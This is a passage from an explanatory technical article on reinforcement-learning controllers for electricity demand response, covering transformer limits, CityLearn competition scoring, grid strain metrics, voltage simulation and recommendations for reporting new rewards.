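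A little overload remained because the limit affected the agent only through its reward. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues state that the learned policy does not guarantee avoiding overload in any particular interval. Early in training, it overloaded the single transformer more than Round-Robin did.

They also tested a hard limit that acts after the agent has chosen. The controller subtracts a transformer's other load from its rating, and if the cars request more than the remainder, it scales every request down by the same factor. If households use 30 kW of a 42 kW transformer and the cars request 20 kW, each car gets 60% of its request. In the tests, the limit removed all overload under both the learned agent and Round-Robin. It reduced the energy delivered by 0.035% under the learned agent and by 1.9% under Round-Robin. A simple rule with a hard limit can therefore protect a transformer as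 well as a trained agent can.

### Asking a district to follow a constant load

A cap still allows abrupt changes in load below it. A stricter approach sets a target for every hour. In *Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts*, Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy (2026) set a constant target for the combined load of 25 simulated homes in a Vermont climate, equal to the district's average load without control. The homes had heat pumps, solar panels and batteries. The learned agents trained on January data, and all controllers were tested on February data.

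The learned agents' reward penalises discomfort and the gap between the district's load and the target. For a gap of g, the tracking penalty is g²/2 up to a threshold δ, and δ × (|g| − δ/2) beyond it. If δ were 10 kW, gaps of 5, 10 and 20 kW would incur penalties of 12.5, 50 and 150. The linear part stops a few extreme hours from dominating training, but it also weakens the incentive to reduce the worst peaks. With the same δ, moving 1 kWh from an hour 40 kW above the target to one 20 kW above it wouldn't change the total tracking penalty.

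Mohammadi and colleagues compared five controllers:

- The rule-based controller charges batteries at night, discharges them in the afternoon and evening, and runs the heating by thermostat.
- Central predictive control plans every battery and heat pump together, 12 hours ahead, and revises the plan each hour.
- Independent SAC gives each home its own agent, though all the agents share one reward.
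- MAPPO also gives each home an agent, but the agents learn with a central critic.
- The hybrid plans the batteries centrally and has a SAC agent in each home run the heating.

| Controller | Bias (%) | Hourly error (%) | Variation (%) | Time outside comfort range (%) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 42.3 | 74.6 | 61 | 14.1 | 26.8 |
| Central predictive | 8.8 | 56.7 | 56 | 24.8 | 105.9 |
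| Independent SAC | 24.8 | 61.5 | 56 | 17.5 | 46.9 |
| MAPPO | 37.8 | 71.7 | 61 | 19.2 | 125.6 |
| Hybrid | 4.8 | 57.1 | 57 | 16.8 | 102.5 |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the hybrid strikes the best balance, with the lowest bias and fewer comfort violations than central predictive control. But bias is the average gap between load and target, so with a constant target it depends only on total energy use. A district that alternated between zero and twice the target would have a bias of zero.

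The hourly error does reflect the shape of the load, and the hybrid and central predictive control are almost tied on it. The variation column removes the bias from this error, using error² = bias² + variation², to leave the load's fluctuation around its own average. This fluctuation ranges only from 56% to 61% of the target. The controllers therefore differed far more in how much electricity the homes used than in how smoothly they used it, and independent SAC agents did as well on smoothness as the central planner.

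The hybrid's comfort result is also mixed. Homes spent less time outside the 20–24 °C range than under central predictive control, but total discomfort was nearly the same because the violations were larger, averaging about 0.9 °C compared with 0.6 °C. Independent SAC had less than half the total discomfort of either.

The central planner received perfect forecasts of the weather and the homes' baseline load, which no real planner would have, so Mohammadi and colleagues present its results as an upper bound. The planner's bias still rose from 1.6% on the January data to 8.8% in February. They attribute the rise partly to thermal models that were fitted in January and no longer matched the homes.

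The independent SAC and MAPPO agents had a different disadvantage. They received the target but not the district's current load, and because the target never changed, it gave them no information about the current hour. Central predictive control and the hybrid both had access to the combined load. Giving the independent agents that load as well would help show whether they need central planning or only better information. MARLISA falls between these two options because its agents share predictions of their own consumption.

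### Fast and slow storage at a steel plant

Dividing the work between controllers can also help when devices respond at different speeds. Paizulamu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) simulated a steel plant with wind and solar power in *Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping*. The plant's electric furnaces draw up to 75 MW each and cannot stop mid-batch.

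Three agents act in sequence. The first schedules production every five minutes. The second controls 1,000 MWh of hydrogen storage every 15 minutes, and its reward penalises the square of the plant's average exchange with the grid over the following period. The third controls a 200 MWh battery every minute, and its reward penalises ramps in that exchange. Each agent observes what the earlier ones have decided, so the battery only has to smooth the fluctuations that remain.

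| Controller | Grid purchases ($ per day) | Ramp violations per day | Decision time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original operation | 46,300 | 283 | – |
| Rule-based control | 9,900 | 250 | 0.1 ms |
| Predictive control | 3,400 | 167 | 18.7 s |
| Three learned agents | 4,000 | 30 | 0.4 ms |

Paizulamu and colleagues report that their learned agents cut purchase costs by 91% compared with the original operation. Simple rules for production and storage achieve most of that saving, so the fall in ramp violations, from 250 a day under those rules to 30 with the agents, is stronger evidence for the agents. Predictive control had slightly lower electricity costs but broke the ramp limit more than five times as often as the agents. It planned only three hours ahead and, like the agents, relied on imperfect forecasts.

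Separate rewards mattered. An agent can easily smooth a factory's load by making less steel. When all three agents shared one reward and one critic, the reward still rose during training, but the plant finished far fewer batches than its daily target of 54.

The plant also allows a direct comparison of hard limits and penalties. The controller blocks any production step that would break the process rules, and the trained agents had no production failures. The ramp limit is only a penalty in the battery agent's reward, and the plant exceeded it in about 2% of minutes.

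### Staggering devices by rule

Some limits need neither a reward nor a learned agent. In Great Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require car chargers to wait for a random time of up to ten minutes before they start charging or change their power. Chargers must also support delays of up to 30 minutes and allow the maximum to be adjusted remotely. The owner can cancel the delay each time, and it doesn't apply while a charger is providing certain response services to the grid, for which a ten-minute wait could be too long.

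The delay slows sudden jumps in load but does little to reduce longer peaks. On the street where 20 cars all begin an hour of charging at 2 AM, the load jumps from 10 to 150 kW. Random delays of up to ten minutes spread that rise out to an average of 14 kW per minute. But every car is charging by 2:10, and the load stays at 150 kW until 3 AM. Even with delays of up to 30 minutes, all 20 cars charge together for half an hour.

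Spreading out the start times lowers the peak only if their range is longer than the charging time. If the cars started at random between midnight and 4 AM, an average of five would be charging at any moment after 1 AM, for an average load of 45 kW. Some would still cluster by chance. At any given moment, there would be about a one in five chance that seven or more cars were charging, for a load of at least 59 kW. A planner could avoid this clustering by assigning the start times.

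The same regulations require chargers to come with default charging hours outside 8–11 AM and 4–10 PM on weekdays, unless the seller includes a demand-response agreement. Owners can change or remove the defaults. If many chargers have the same default start time, they could create a rebound peak that a ten-minute delay would barely reduce.

### Hard limits and reward penalties

A capable agent will still exceed a limit if it gains more reward by doing so than the penalty takes away. In *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning*, Pashaki, Maleki and Badiee (2026) put a capacity limit into the reward of an agent that sets hourly payments for cutting demand. They describe the resulting load as "below or close to" the limit. In a simulation of three households, the ratio of peak to average load fell by about 23%, which is useful but doesn't give a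 network engineer a maximum load to rely on.

A hard limit sets a maximum as long as the controller has accurate measurements and the devices follow its commands. If households draw 2 kW more than the controller's estimate, the transformer can be overloaded by 2 kW. A limit on car charging also can't help when the households' other demand is enough to overload the transformer. Penalties depend on good measurements too. When Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues gave their learned agent charger data that was 15 minutes old, the share of days with overload rose from 0.6% to 22.6%.

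The two approaches need different amounts of private information. Random delays require no data, while a controller that scales down car charging needs the transformer's spare capacity and the power each charger requests, but not the drivers' travel plans. A central planner for heating needs the indoor temperature and a thermal model of every home. The hybrid in the Vermont simulation leaves heating decisions to agents in the homes, so its central planner does not need indoor temperatures.

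Exchanging surcharges between neighbours can reveal a building's electricity use. Each building shares only one number, but that number changes with its use. If a building has only one neighbour, and that neighbour knows the surcharge formula and its settings, the neighbour can work out the building's grid use for any hour in which the surcharge stays above zero. Buildings with several neighbours are harder to monitor in this way.

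Hard limits can have side effects. On a very cold night, it may be impossible to meet both a power limit and a minimum temperature, so someone has to decide which one gives way. Mohammadi and colleagues let their central planner violate the comfort range for a penalty, so that its optimisation always had a solution. The planner then made its largest adjustments in a few homes, whose occupants bore more of the discomfort. A power limit also doesn't restrict ramps below it, since a district can jump from zero to the limit in a single step.

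Scaling every request by the same factor can also encourage agents to request more power than they need. Suppose two cars each need 5 kW and the transformer has 6 kW to spare. If both request 5 kW, each gets 3 kW. If one requests 10 kW instead, it gets 4 kW and the other gets 2 kW. Independent agents rewarded for charging their own cars would learn to request the maximum whenever capacity was short. The transformer would be safe, but the requests would no longer indicate which car needed the power most.

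## How do benchmarks test for strain on the grid?

If an agent's reward leaves out ramping and peak load, both can get worse even as the reward rises. A benchmark therefore has to measure them separately.

In *Winning the CityLearn Challenge*, Khattar and Jin (2023) ran a SAC agent and their own controller ten times each on the same simulated buildings. The figures are ratios to a rule-based controller's results.

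| Measure | SAC agent | Khattar and Jin's controller |
|---|---|---|
| Ramping | 1.145 | 0.781 |
| 1 − load factor | 1.158 | 1.010 |
| Average daily peak | 1.180 | 0.996 |
| Highest peak | 1.077 | 0.962 |
| Electricity use | 0.995 | 1.006 |
| Carbon emissions | 1.000 | 1.007 |

A benchmark that measured only electricity use and carbon would rank the SAC agent first and would not show that its daily peaks were 18% higher than the rule-based controller's. The two controllers differ in much more than their objectives, so the comparison can't establish that the SAC agent's reward caused the higher peaks. But it does show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of measures.

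### Scoring in the CityLearn competitions

CityLearn's developers ran a competition every year from 2020 to 2023 and changed the scoring each time.

| Competition | Baseline | Measures in the score | Share for load shape | Share for the highest peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Rule-based controller | Ramping, load factor, daily peak, highest peak, electricity use | 80% | 20% |
| 2021 | Rule-based controller | The same, plus carbon | 67% | 17% |
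| 2022, Phases I and II | Batteries idle | Cost, carbon | 0% | 0% |
| 2022, Phase III | Batteries idle | Cost, carbon, ramping, load factor | 33% | None directly |
| 2023, Phase I | Devices not controlled | Comfort, carbon, ramping, load factor, daily peak, highest peak | 60% | 15% |
| 2023, Phase II | Devices not controlled | The same, plus resilience to power cuts | 30% | 7.5% |

In 2020, the winning team, pikapika, scored 0.879, according to Vázquez-Canteli and colleagues, and its ramping averaged 31% less than the rule-based controller's. The runner-up scored 0.967. The other two finalists scored 1.028 and 1.068, both worse than the rule-based controller.

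The 2021 competition gave contestants no training period, so their agents had to learn while the simulation ran, for up to four simulated years. Khattar and Jin won with a total score of 0.944, while the next two teams both scored 1.070. The winners' "coordination score", a separate average of only the four measures of load shape, was 0.915.

Their controller plans the rest of the day for each building by minimising the sum of

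|E_t − E_(t−1)| + θ_t × E_t

over the remaining hours. E_t is the building's planned net consumption and θ_t is a made-up electricity price for that hour of the day. The first term penalises ramps directly. The controller learns the made-up prices by trying several sets and favouring those that worked best. After each day it also raises the price slightly in the two hours with the highest consumption and lowers it in the others. Each building learns its own prices, so the buildings need not all choose the same cheap hour.

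### The late grid measure of 2022

The 2022 competition initially scored only cost and carbon. The organisers added a grid measure at the end of September, about eleven weeks after the start and five weeks before the close. Nweye and colleagues define it as

D = ½ × (R ÷ R₀) + ½ × ((1 − L) ÷ (1 − L₀))

where R is the district's ramping over the year and L is its load factor, calculated for each 730-hour month and averaged. R₀ and L₀ are the values with idle batteries. The final score was the average of D and the corresponding ratios for cost and carbon.

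In the six-hour house example, the even and uneven releases both score 0.33 on cost and on carbon, assuming a lossless battery, a constant price and constant carbon intensity. Their D scores differ. If the six hours are the whole test, D is 0.22 for the even release and 0.75 for the uneven one.

D divides each part by its baseline before averaging. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* instead adds ramping to (1 − load factor), then divides the sum by its baseline. A year's ramping can reach thousands of kilowatts, so the load factor would barely affect that version of the grid cost.

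The organisers supplied a SAC agent as one of the baselines. Its hourly reward was

r = min(0, −E) × (T + O)

where E is net consumption, T is the electricity price and O is the carbon intensity. The reward has no term for ramps or peaks, so it covers the first two phases' objectives but not the third's. To avoid starting with random actions, the agent followed a tuned rule-based controller for its first 7,000 steps. It beat the other baselines on the final score but lost to the top eight submissions.

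The grid measure was also the hardest for contestants to improve. The median result was 0.792 for cost, 0.940 for carbon and 0.996 for D, so the typical entry cut the electricity bill by about a fifth but barely changed the shape of the load.

### How the leading teams handled ramps

D is hard to optimise hour by hour because the load factor depends on the month's highest load, which may not have happened yet. The runner-up, ambitiousengineers, called the grid costs "non-causal" for this reason and replaced them with a proxy that penalised high net consumption. The team then trained a neural network with fewer than 200 parameters to adjust the plans of all the houses together.

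The third-placed team, CUFE, put ramps into a linear programme. For each house, the programme plans the next 24 hours of battery use from forecasts of demand and solar output. Absolute values aren't linear, so it adds a variable R_i for each hour's ramp, with two constraints:

- R_i ≥ N_i − N_(i−1)
- R_i ≥ N_(i−1) − N_i

N_i is the planned net load in hour i, and R_i is the size of the change in load from one hour to the next. If the load falls by 3 kW, the constraints require R_i to be at least −3 and at least 3. The programme minimises R_i, so R_i equals 3. Another variable measures how far the plan exceeds the highest load of the previous 730 hours. Ramps get half the weight of cost, which matches their share of D.

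CUFE solved this programme separately for each house, so it penalised ramps that a neighbour's load would have cancelled. The fifth-placed team, Greener, made a similar simplification by replacing the district's ramping with an upper bound that splits into one part per house. The two teams with the best grid scores trained policies for the houses jointly. The winner, Together, combined jointly trained agents with an optimiser that planned for many possible futures. Joint training may explain the two teams' lead on grid scores, but the teams' forecasts and algorithms also differed.

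Scores from before and after the rule change can't be compared directly because the earlier phases used different groups of houses and did not measure D. But *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* lists the final results for the top eight entries, which can be re-ranked without the grid measure.

| Entry | Cost | Carbon | Grid (D) | Official rank | Rank on cost and carbon |
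|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 0.718 | 0.864 | 0.821 | 1 | 1 |
| ambitiousengineers | 0.748 | 0.863 | 0.827 | 2 | 4 |
| CUFE | 0.750 | 0.859 | 0.872 | 3 | 3 |
| DivMARL | 0.737 | 0.859 | 0.905 | 4 | 2 |
| Greener | 0.740 | 0.879 | 0.902 | 5 | 6 |
| EVERGi, predictive control | 0.718 | 0.910 | 0.893 | 6 | 7 |
| EVERGi, decision trees | 0.732 | 0.882 | 0.946 | 7 | 5 |
| LA_gang | 0.734 | 0.914 | 0.936 | 8 | 8 |

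The averages of cost and carbon range only from 0.791 to 0.824, while D ranges from 0.821 to 0.946, so entries that were almost level on cost and carbon differed considerably in their effect on the grid. The new ranking can't show what the teams would have built if the organisers had not added D, because the teams all knew about D when they chose their final entries.

### Comfort and power cuts in 2023

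In the 2023 competition, the agent could also control the heat pumps in the simulated homes. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2023 Citylearn Challenge*, the contestants' starter kit, gives the final weights as 0.3 for comfort, 0.1 for carbon, 0.3 for the grid and 0.3 for resilience to power cuts. The grid part averages ramping, 1 minus the load factor, the average daily peak and the highest peak of the whole test. In the first phase, the grid part had a weight of 0.6, and there was no resilience score.

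*Winning the 2023 CityLearn Challenge* (Garmendia, Morri and colleagues, 2024) describes the winning method, which uses no reinforcement learning. Separate controllers for temperature, hot water and batteries propose actions for each home, and a central controller adjusts them to smooth the combined load. If the central controller forecasts a load more than two standard deviations above the average, it cuts cooling until the load is back within bounds.

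Garmendia and colleagues chose their temperature settings to suit the competition's scoring, which they found favoured comfort. They tested many settings that traded comfort against electricity use and picked the one with the best score.

| Entry | Public score | Final score | Discomfort | Ramping | Highest peak | Unserved energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.562 | 0.565 | 0.132 | 0.892 | 0.811 | 0.448 |
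| Second | 0.464 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.783 | 0.789 | 0.278 |
| Third | 0.508 | 0.582 | 0.203 | 0.798 | 0.792 | 0.508 |
| Winner, revised later | 0.522 | 0.548 | 0.129 | 0.845 | 0.958 | 0.316 |

The winner had the highest ramping of the three finalists and won mainly on comfort.

These figures need some caution because only the revised entry's sub-scores reproduce its total. Applying the official weights to all the published sub-scores gives 0.573 for the winner, 0.527 for the second team and 0.551 for the third, which would put the winner last. The sub-scores may come partly from different test data than the totals.

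### What can a good score conceal?

Averaging lets an improvement on one metric offset a problem on another. In one climate zone in 2020, the runner-up's highest peak was 13% above the baseline, but its ramping was 22% lower and its average score was a respectable 0.984. Smoother load during the rest of the year doesn't keep a transformer from overloading at the peak.

Similarly, the revised 2023 entry's highest peak was 18% above the original's, but this added only 0.011 to its score, while serving more of the homes' demand during power cuts lowered it by 0.020. Under those weights, raising the highest peak by 10% of its baseline value worsens an entry's score no more than leaving homes uncomfortable for an extra 2.5% of occupied hours.

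The choice of baseline can also make an agent look better, and the competitions switched from a rule-based controller to uncontrolled devices in 2022. Results can differ even when the baseline is a rule-based controller in both tests. MARLISA, the method in which buildings share predictions, cut ramping by 35% in its developers' tests, but in Khattar and Jin's tests its ramping was 2% higher than the baseline's. The two tests may have differed in their rules, their buildings or the time allowed for learning, but we can't tell which from the ratios alone.

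Hourly data don't show changes within the hour. Suppose the 20 cars on the street with one transformer each need 3.5 kWh and all charge at 7 kW from 2:00 to 2:30 AM. With 10 kW of other demand, the street draws 150 kW for half an hour and then 10 kW. The hourly record shows only the average, 80 kW. An agent that staggered the cars across the hour would nearly halve the real peak but get the same score.

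The competitions also tested few homes. The final 2023 test had six, and contestants had already trained on three of them. The public leaderboard used only those three, and the eventual winner trailed both of its rivals on it. In the final test, which added three homes and covered different months, the rivals' scores worsened by 24% and 15%, while the winner's barely changed. CUFE had a similar problem in 2022, when a demand forecast built from the five training houses did very poorly on the other twelve.

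A small district can also understate herding. When homes use electricity independently, their random ups and downs partly cancel, and the remaining fluctuations are about four times as large relative to the average load for six homes as for 100. Synchronised charging doesn't cancel, so it would dominate the peak among 100 homes but may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation among six.

### Simulating wires and voltages

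The competitions calculate all their grid measures from the district's total load, so the measures ignore where the load is, even though its location affects voltage on a real street. Suppose the wiring from the transformer to a nearby house has a resistance of 0.05 ohms, and the wiring from there to a house at the end of the street adds 0.15 ohms. At 230 volts, a 10 kW load draws about 43 amps. If the far house draws it, the voltage there falls by 8.7 volts, or 3.8%. If the near house draws it, the voltage at the far house falls by only 2.2 volts, but CityLearn records the same 10 kW in both cases.

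In *AutoB2G*, Zhang, Sethuvenkatraman and colleagues (2026) connect CityLearn to two programs that calculate power flow through a network, and use language models to assemble simulations from written requests. In their test of controllers, eight buildings share a low-voltage network modelled on real Australian ones. They trained SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) agents, each with and without a voltage penalty in the reward, with three random seeds per group.

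| Controller | Electricity use (% of no control) | Temperature shortfall (°C) | Lowest voltage (% of nominal) | Voltage readings outside limits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100 | 0.2 | 86.9 | 35.2 |
| Rule-based | 122 | 0.6 | 87.2 | 42.1 |
| SAC, no voltage penalty | 80 | 3.1 | 90.5 | 6.6 |
| SAC, voltage penalty | 68 | 4.7 | 90.8 | 2.1 |
| PPO, no voltage penalty | 79 | 6.4 | 93.7 | 1.1 |
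| PPO, voltage penalty | 71 | 7.3 | 95.3 | 0.1 |

The voltage penalty cut the SAC agents' violations by about two thirds but hardly changed the lowest voltage. A penalty can therefore reduce the number of violations without making the worst one much less severe. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the limits of penalties in a reward.

Agents without the voltage penalty also reduced violations, from 35.2% to 6.6% or less. On this overloaded network, using less electricity reduced the strain on the wires, which shows that a reward without a grid term does not necessarily harm the grid. But the agents saved much of that electricity by leaving the buildings cold, and the voltage penalty made them colder still, with a shortfall of 7 °C that no household would accept in return for steady voltage.

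The rule-based controller did worse than no control on every measure except the lowest voltage, where it was slightly better. An agent that used 10% less electricity than this controller would still use 10% more than buildings with no control.

AutoB2G can also calculate how heavily each line is loaded and what happens if one fails, but the only network results in the comparison of controllers are voltages. The comparison also leaves out ramping and peak load, so it can't show how well CityLearn's usual measures predict problems on the network.

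### What to report for a new reward

Researchers who propose a reward for demand-response agents could avoid most of these problems by reporting the following:

- The complete reward formula, with the units and weights of its terms and the order of any normalisation. Adding raw ramping to a load factor makes the load factor almost irrelevant.
- Ramping, average daily peak, highest peak and load factor as separate figures, in physical units as well as ratios. A combined score can improve while the highest peak rises by 18%.
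- Results for the same buildings with idle devices and with a well-tuned rule-based controller. Poor rules can make a harmful agent look good.
- The agent's score on its own reward beside the best achievable score, so that readers can tell a poor objective from poor training.
- Electricity use, comfort and unserved demand beside every grid result. Agents can protect a network by leaving homes cold.
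- The largest rise within one hour and within three hours, and at least one test with steps of 15 minutes or less. Hourly averages can turn a 150 kW peak into 80 kW.
- Results on homes and months that the agent did not train on, including a district of 100 homes or more. The leading entry on three familiar homes in 2023 lost its lead on six.
- The lowest voltage, the share of readings outside the limits and the heaviest loading of any line or transformer, from a power-flow simulation. The district's total load can't show where on the street the strain occurs.
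- Every sub-score from the same test runs as the total, with the spread across random seeds. Readers should be able to recompute the ranking, which the published 2023 figures don't allow.
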